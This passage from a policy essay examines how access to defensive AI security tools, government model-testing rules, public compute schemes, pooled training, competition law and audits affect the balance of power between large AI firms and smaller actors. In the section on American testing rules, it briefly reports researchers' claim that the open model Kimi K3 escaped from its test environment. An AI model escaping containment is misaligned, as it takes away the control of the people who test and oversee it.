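| A clinic with custom software that nobody has checked | No repair | – | 180 | From day 180 onwards |

The first user gets complete protection without approval or payment, which is the best argument for Glasswing. The head start protects the hospital only partly and eventually leaves the clinic to defend itself. A published fix can also show attackers where the weakness was, so the hospital may be in danger from day 60. If the lag for open models is about four months, the shortest AISI measured, the hospital is exposed for about 210 days instead of 150.

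The lag also limits how long approved companies can charge for any one capability. If an open model can do the same work six months later, customers can buy the service from somebody else or do it themselves. But each new frontier model begins another lag, so approved companies could stay six months ahead for years, even though each of their tools soon became free.

So the clinic might have to buy the newest protection from an approved company, at least until open models catch up. The price will depend mainly on how many approved firms compete for its business. OpenAI offers $1 billion in credits to defenders who can't afford Daybreak, with priority for essential services, nonprofits, maintainers and others, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Split equally among 200,000 organisations, that would give each $5,000, which could pay for a useful check of a small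 program but not for continuous protection.

Restricting some tools may still be justified, even if it concentrates some power. Amodei's example on Anthropic's website is a tool that could help turn a virus into a weapon long before a defence was ready. The case for permanently restricting most cyber tools is weaker, because a supplier can often send a fix to millions of computers within days.

### How American testing rules treat open models

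The US government helps decide who gets early access. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A classified test of cyber skill determines which models are covered, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. Participating developers may also work with officials to choose the trusted partners.

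Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could turn this role against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests this worry is realistic. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for weaknesses and distribute fixes, working with rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, among others. If it works, it will help some of the organisations least able to use the tools themselves.

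The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the resulting framework is voluntary in name only. That claim is hard to judge because the administration finalised the framework by early August without publishing it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part.

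The framework at first exempted open-weight models made by American companies, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). A week later, Wired reported that the White House planned to include open models once they reached the level of the leading closed ones, such as GPT-5.6. *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, notes that no criteria or start date had appeared. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer.

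The order does not require anyone to submit an open-weight model for testing, and the reported plan would only extend a voluntary scheme. There is a good case for testing strong open models before release, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Tech Policy Press argues for including them and cites researchers who say that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment. But Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, is a Chinese company and may not want to give an American intelligence agency an early copy. If only American developers take part, the review could delay their open releases but not those of Chinese developers.

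A separate voluntary agreement, the White House Accord, covers companies however they release their models. Six companies signed it in September, including Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open-weight models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An auditor can check a model before its release but can't monitor the copies that people download.

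### Other ways to share defensive tools

Having the developer approve users is only one way to control access. The alternatives differ mainly in who gets the tool first and who can overrule a refusal.

| Design | Who gets the tool | Who decides | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Everybody at once | The developer | Attackers get it too, and nobody can withdraw it |
| Delayed release | Chosen defenders first, everybody later | The developer, on a fixed schedule | Slow users are exposed when the delay ends |
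| Tiered approval | People who pass checks | The developer, sometimes with a government | Arbitrary refusals |
| Free service for maintainers | A specialist team, which gives maintainers the repairs | Whoever pays for the team | It misses software that nobody selects |
| Independent licensing | Anyone who meets published criteria | A body separate from developers | Delay, and capture by the industry |

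Open release gives a small defender the most independence, as Hugging Face found. It works best for capabilities that attackers already have, because withholding them hurts only people who follow the rules. Security executives made a similar argument about the suspension of Fable 5, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

Delaying the public release of a defensive AI tool gives suppliers time to repair common software first. The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after an independent evaluation of the risks. A fixed date would stop the head start from becoming permanent. But the evaluators would also need the power to postpone a release, and developers that profit from delay would have a reason to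 encourage postponements.

A free service avoids handing out a dangerous tool, because only the specialists use the tool. OpenAI already has one called Patch the Planet, through which it and the security firm Trail of Bits find and repair weaknesses in open-source software, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Such a service probably offers the most protection per dollar for software that millions of people share. But maintainers have to trust the repairs, and they depend on a company that could end the programme.

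An independent body would be the best way to handle refusals. Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the second application. It reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. An independent body could hear the applicant's side and require the company to give reasons. The body would need to decide urgent cases within hours to be useful during an attack.

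Stigler would expect such a body to drift towards the interests of the firms it supervises. One protection is to require it to approve everyone who meets the published criteria, with no quota. Amateur radio works roughly like this in many countries, where anyone who passes the exam can get a licence and existing operators can't vote to keep a newcomer out. Another protection is to choose most of the board from groups that need the tools, such as hospitals and open-source projects, and to bar companies that sell security from judging possible competitors.

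Combining these designs looks better than using any one alone. A free service could repair shared software first, while defenders who need to use the tools themselves could get trusted access with an independent appeal. Fixed dates for wider release would then limit how long anyone stayed ahead. The body should be able to refuse a date for a biological tool, but should have to explain any refusal for an ordinary code scanner.

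### What entrenchment would look like

Admission rates are the easiest evidence to collect. The companies' guides give criteria and target times but don't report how many applicants are accepted. The companies could publish acceptance rates and waiting times by applicants' size, country and type of work. If large firms were admitted in two weeks and qualified small ones waited four months, the schemes would favour incumbents even if they eventually accepted the same share of each. The figures would miss people who never applied, so somebody should also survey small hospitals and volunteer maintainers.

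Prices would show whether exclusive access gave the approved firms market power. A researcher could track what a clinic pays for the same security check over two or three years and compare it with the cost of performing the check, which AI should reduce. If that cost fell by 80% and the price hardly moved, the approved firms would be keeping most of the savings. It would also be a sign of market power if new security companies stopped entering the market or could survive only as resellers.

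Time to repair matters most to people outside the schemes. For each serious weakness, an investigator could record when a partner first found it, when the supplier published a repair, and when organisations inside and outside the scheme installed it. A gap between the two groups would prove little by itself, because small hospitals were slow to install updates long before Glasswing existed. The investigator would need to check whether the gap has grown since April 2026 between organisations of similar size that use the same software. If partners now repair a weakness in five days instead of 30 while outsiders still take 90, attackers have more reason than before to target the outsiders.

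## What would have to accompany open access for power to spread?

Timely security repairs make a clinic safer, but neither they nor open weights give it more chips, data or customers. Governments could supply computers, volunteers could pool theirs, and competition law could make it easier to leave a large cloud company or reach that company's customers. Courts, auditors and legislatures could also restrain the largest owners directly, which would limit what they can do to the clinic without giving it new resources.

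### Public computers

In a public compute scheme, a government owns or rents the machines, applicants describe their projects, and reviewers allocate computing time, often for free. The American scheme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in January 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's first machines had about the capacity of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of that capacity and was due to close in October 2024.

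NAIRR projects also got only part of each machine's time. CSET calculated that their allocations totaled 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The machines could have done that many in ten days at full speed. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents could do the same work in about a quarter of an hour.

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that a new operations centre will get $35 million over five years. That money pays for coordination, a website and user support, not a large new computer. About 900 research teams and educators have used NAIRR so far.

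NAIRR depends heavily on donations. NSF, the American science agency that leads it, lists more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. During the pilot, NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park would donate a million hours of H100 time, almost as much as CSET's entire total. Marciniak argues that universities need enough computing power to test claims about AI without depending on the firms they are evaluating, but NAIRR gives them only some of that independence.

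Britain owns its AI supercomputers. In a written answer to Parliament, a minister said that Isambard-AI had about 5,448 Nvidia chips in April, the same number as at its launch nine months earlier (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The UK government lists them as GH200s, each of which contains roughly one H100. A smaller machine in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel chips. The government plans to expand this public computing resource twentyfold by 2030.

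The European Union has larger plans. In January, EuroHPC JU (2026), which buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, listed 27,104 GH200s in three machines as coming soon. It also oversees 19 "AI factories", which combine public supercomputers with training and technical help. It expects the largest to have around 25,000 advanced processors each (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories*, 2026). Some are still at an early stage. For example, EuroHPC JU signed the contract for one German factory's computer only in March (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

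"Gigafactories" would come next, with more than 100,000 processors each. In July, EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) invited companies to build up to seven. EuroHPC JU will choose the winners in early 2027 and expects them to start work within 18 months. Industry would run the sites, and governments would buy computing time as "anchor" customers.

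| Scheme | H100-equivalents | Share of Google's 5 million | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's first machines | About 5,000 | 0.1% | April 2024; most of the capacity was due to close that year |
| Isambard-AI | About 5,400 | 0.1% | Running |
| Three EU machines | About 27,000 | 0.5% | "Coming soon" in January 2026 |
| Seven EU gigafactories | About 1.6 million | 32% | Planned for 2028 |

The last row is a generous estimate. It assumes that all seven go ahead with 100,000 processors each, and that each processor is as fast as Google's newest chip, which is 2.3 times as fast as an H100. Public users would get only the time that governments bought, and Google's fleet will have grown by 2028. The NAIRR estimate is also rough, because CSET compared chips on 16-bit operations and Epoch's figure for Google uses 8-bit ones.

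Isambard-AI is a tenth of a percent the size of Google's fleet, but it has enough chips to run more than 200 copies of Kimi K3. A few hundred research groups could use it to run one of the strongest open models without asking a cloud company for access.

Public machines could also matter if companies stopped releasing open models. Suppose a new model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in China's draft export rules, and each H100 runs at 40% of its top speed. Isambard-AI would need about a year and a half to train it, the three EU machines three and a half months if they could work as one, and a gigafactory about two weeks. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wants public money to come with conditions such as open licences. That condition could give Europe a supply of open models that didn't depend on Moonshot's or Meta's plans.

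The schemes have other weaknesses. EuroHPC takes six months to review requests for its largest allocations, which is longer than open models lag behind closed ones on average. EuroHPC offers faster routes for AI projects and start-ups, but interface's *The European Union’s AI Factories* warns that limited engagement with private companies may reduce the factories' effect on innovation. Public ownership also shifts some of the dependence to the chip supplier. Converge Digest reports that nearly every major European AI factory announced so far relies on Nvidia's chips, networking and software.

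### CalCompute and the campuses

California's planned public cloud, CalCompute, has no chips. SB 53, the state law that Anthropic supported, calls for a 14-member consortium to design it and report by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only when the state sets money aside. In March 2026, California Compute, a coalition campaigning for the project, still listed the money as pending. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026) has no entry for CalCompute. The money could be elsewhere in the budget, though there is little sign of it.

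CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that about 20 college districts and campuses can already use AI computing over a shared fibre network. The largest site, UC San Diego, runs a chatbot on its own supercomputer. The university's head of AI strategy says open-weight models are adequate for the "vast majority of users". Researchers who run their own model also don't have to worry that a company will change it halfway through an experiment.

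UC San Diego still offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models too, because some heavy users may need them. In November the University of California announced that it would buy ChatGPT for all ten campuses, at $1.2 million a year according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC jumps into AI with systemwide OpenAI deal as faculty urge caution* (2026). At $3 an hour each, the same money would rent 46 H100s for a year. Those would not quite be enough to run two copies of Kimi K3, which would have to serve hundreds of thousands of people. The fee covers only basic models, and campuses pay extra for better ones.

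The state's community colleges are asking for $21 million to build an independent network, which they say would cost a "fraction" of commercial products. OpenAI's low price makes that hard to believe for ordinary chatbots, so privacy and control are stronger reasons to build the network.

### Pooling private computers

Volunteers and small companies own chips too, but those chips are spread across many places. In ordinary training, the chips share their changes to the weights after every step, often every few seconds. For a model with 10 billion parameters at 4 bytes each, one set of changes is 40 gigabytes, which would take almost an hour to send over a 100-megabit internet connection.

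The solution is to share less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 100 steps and then sends a compressed record of the changes to its weights. The sites average these changes and continue training from the result. Sharing once every 100 steps, with one byte per parameter instead of four, reduces the traffic 400-fold. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers on three continents.

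A common rule of thumb gives the amount of calculation in a training run:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² operations. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest run of this kind, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many as Covenant-72B.

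Epoch AI found in December 2025 that training runs spread across the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, and frontier runs about fivefold. The gap would close in five years if both rates continued, but early growth is easy when the first runs are tiny. To match Grok 4 in 100 days, volunteers would have to lend about 145,000 H100s, with a rental value of around $1 billion, and better ways of sharing weights would not make those chips less scarce.

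Prime Intellect itself trained INTELLECT-3, a stronger model from November 2025, on 512 chips in a single cluster. It started from an open model by Z.ai. Large companies can also use the same methods to link their own sites. Epoch AI has estimated that one company could spread a very large training run over about two dozen data centres.

Pooling computers can help people run models as well as train them. In 2022, the Petals project split BLOOM across volunteers' graphics cards so people could use a model far too large for their own machines. The system was slow, and it exposed each user's text to strangers' computers, so a dissident would be better off with a small model on a laptop.

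### Switching rules and duties to share

Competition law can give small actors better terms for what they rent or buy, but regulators first have to find out what the large firms have agreed among themselves. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The contracts gave the cloud companies shares of revenue, some rights over decisions, and access to sensitive information about the developers' business. They also required the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch and for others to get chips. The report did not find that anyone had broken the law or require any company to change a contract.

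A British inquiry into cloud services found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the British market, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. It blamed technical barriers, charges for moving data out and Microsoft's software licences. The inquiry recommended that the UK's competition authority investigate whether both companies should come under a special regime with rules of conduct, but imposed no remedies itself.

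The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, goes further. Cloud customers need to give at most two months' notice to switch providers, and the old provider must normally complete the move within 30 days. Providers may charge no more than their own costs for the switch, and nothing from 12 January 2027. A firm moving 100 terabytes would save $9,000 at a typical list price of nine cents a gigabyte. National authorities enforce the Act, but many governments had not appointed one when it took effect. Google still dropped some transfer charges in Europe shortly before that date, so the Act had some effect before anyone enforced it.

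Users of open models can often switch hosts easily already. The Data Act helps them more with moving the files and programs they use with the model, which can tie a company to one cloud even when the model is free. But the right to switch is of limited use if every other host is short of chips.

A duty to share can give competitors resources that switching rules do not. In September 2025 an American judge, who had earlier found that Google illegally monopolised search, ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. He also barred exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini assistant. The order gives rivals some data and a chance to reach customers, which open weights do not provide. Google has appealed, and as the Android case showed, final rulings can take more than a decade.

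Governments could apply the same idea to chips by making each hyperscaler rent out a fixed share of its fleet at cost. By Epoch's figures, the five companies own about 14 million H100-equivalents, so 1% would be 140,000, or 26 times Isambard-AI. The reserved share would also grow with the fleets, whereas a public supercomputer of fixed size falls further behind every year. Such a duty can fail, as it has in cable television. Since 1984, American law has required large cable companies to set aside 10% to 15% of their channels for independent programmers, but few programmers have used them, partly because of the price of leasing them. A rule for chips would need a regulator to set the price and decide who qualified.

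### Limits on the largest owners

Rules can also narrow the gap by limiting how much compute the larger side uses. Suppose each side's chance of winning a dispute is proportional to the compute it uses, and one side has 1,000 units while the other has one. The small side wins about once in 1,000 disputes. Giving it ten times as much compute raises that to about once in 100. If a court instead limits the large side to ten units, the small side wins once in 11 without any more compute.

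Marciniak thinks private power over people's rights is most dangerous when four things coincide: people need the service, they can't easily replace the provider, the provider's decisions are hard to inspect, and nobody can review them effectively. Competition law addresses the difficulty of replacing a provider, while audits and courts address secrecy and the lack of review. This is the best argument for Amodei's view that impartial institutions protect people more than the spread of models does.

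Courts can order a company to stop a practice or pay money, and whoever sues doesn't need as much computing power as the company. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over an alleged AI-driven cyberattack, accusing it of having "misled and endangered the public", the Los Angeles Times reports. The University of California announced its ChatGPT deal the same week. A state can evidently sue a company that one of its own institutions is buying from, though a government that ran all its services on OpenAI's models might be slower to sue.

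Audits give outsiders information that a company would prefer to keep private, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, which weakens the audit. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid huge debts. Congress later banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. The outside auditors in the White House Accord need similar rules, and preferably someone other than the AI company should select them.

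Separation of functions stops one owner from using control of an essential service against its competitors. In 1906 Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods that they produced themselves, because a railway with its own coal mines could treat rival mines badly. A similar rule for AI might stop a company that rents chips to developers from selling competing models, or require it to run the two businesses separately. The rule would have drawbacks, since Google designs its chips and models together, which probably improves both. It would also need careful wording, because in 1909 the Supreme Court decided that the railway law still let a railway carry coal from a company in which it only owned shares.

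Limits on government use matter most for coercive power. However many people ran AI models on their laptops, the largest owners of computers could still read a whole country's messages, but a law requiring a judge's approval for each named target would make most of that capacity useless for legal surveillance. A legislature can also refuse to pay for systems it considers too dangerous and require human officers to approve arrests or the use of force.

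### Who watches the institutions?

The main objection is that industry may capture the people who enforce these limits, as Stigler's theory predicts. The largest AI companies have far more money for lobbyists and experts than their users do. Capture by a government is just as serious. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members, although the law then allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. A president who can remove officials at will may be able to decide which companies they investigate.

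Secrecy makes capture worse. After the September 2001 attacks, the US National Security Agency collected records of millions of Americans' phone calls, and from 2006 a secret court repeatedly approved the collection. The public learned the details only when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked them to journalists in 2013. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection that year. The press, the appeals court and Congress eventually corrected the secret court's failure, but only after years.

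That history supports having several institutions that don't answer to the same person. It also shows a role for dispersal that Amodei's argument tends to understate. Reporters needed their own computers and lawyers to publish what Snowden gave them. If every journalist, auditor and opposition party had to rent AI from companies that the government could order to cut them off, the next secret surveillance programme might last longer. But the reporters' computers would have done little good without courts willing to rule against the government.

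### Comparing the measures

Each measure can help small actors do more, reduce the advantage of large ones, or both.

| Measure | Does it raise small actors' absolute power? | Does it narrow the relative gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Yes, for people whose projects qualify | Hardly at today's size; gigafactories might help Europe |
| Pooled private compute | A little, by letting groups train modest models | No, because large owners can use the same methods |
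| Switching rules | Yes, through cheaper and safer renting | Slightly, by reducing cloud companies' hold on customers |
| Duties to share data, customers or chips | Yes | Yes in the markets they cover, if the price is fair |
| Courts and audits | Only indirectly | Yes, if the large actor has to obey |
| Separation of functions | Only indirectly | Yes against companies, little against a state |
| Limits on government use | No | Yes for coercive power, if independent people enforce them |

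Measures that hand out resources increase what smaller actors can do, but they do little to narrow the gap with the largest actors, mostly because the largest budgets are growing so fast. The main exception is a duty to rent out a fixed percentage of chips. Limits on large actors narrow the gap but add little to what smaller actors can do. They are the only measures in the table that offer much protection against an army or a police force, and a hostile government would try hardest to weaken them.

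Some of the cheapest improvements would come from using one measure to support another, such as using public computers to support audits. An auditor who rents chips from the company under investigation can lose access to them, and so can a university that relies on donated cloud time. A hundred of the chips in Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer, would add very little to Google's fleet, but they could run four copies of a model as large as Kimi K3 for an auditor, and no AI company could cut off the auditor's access.
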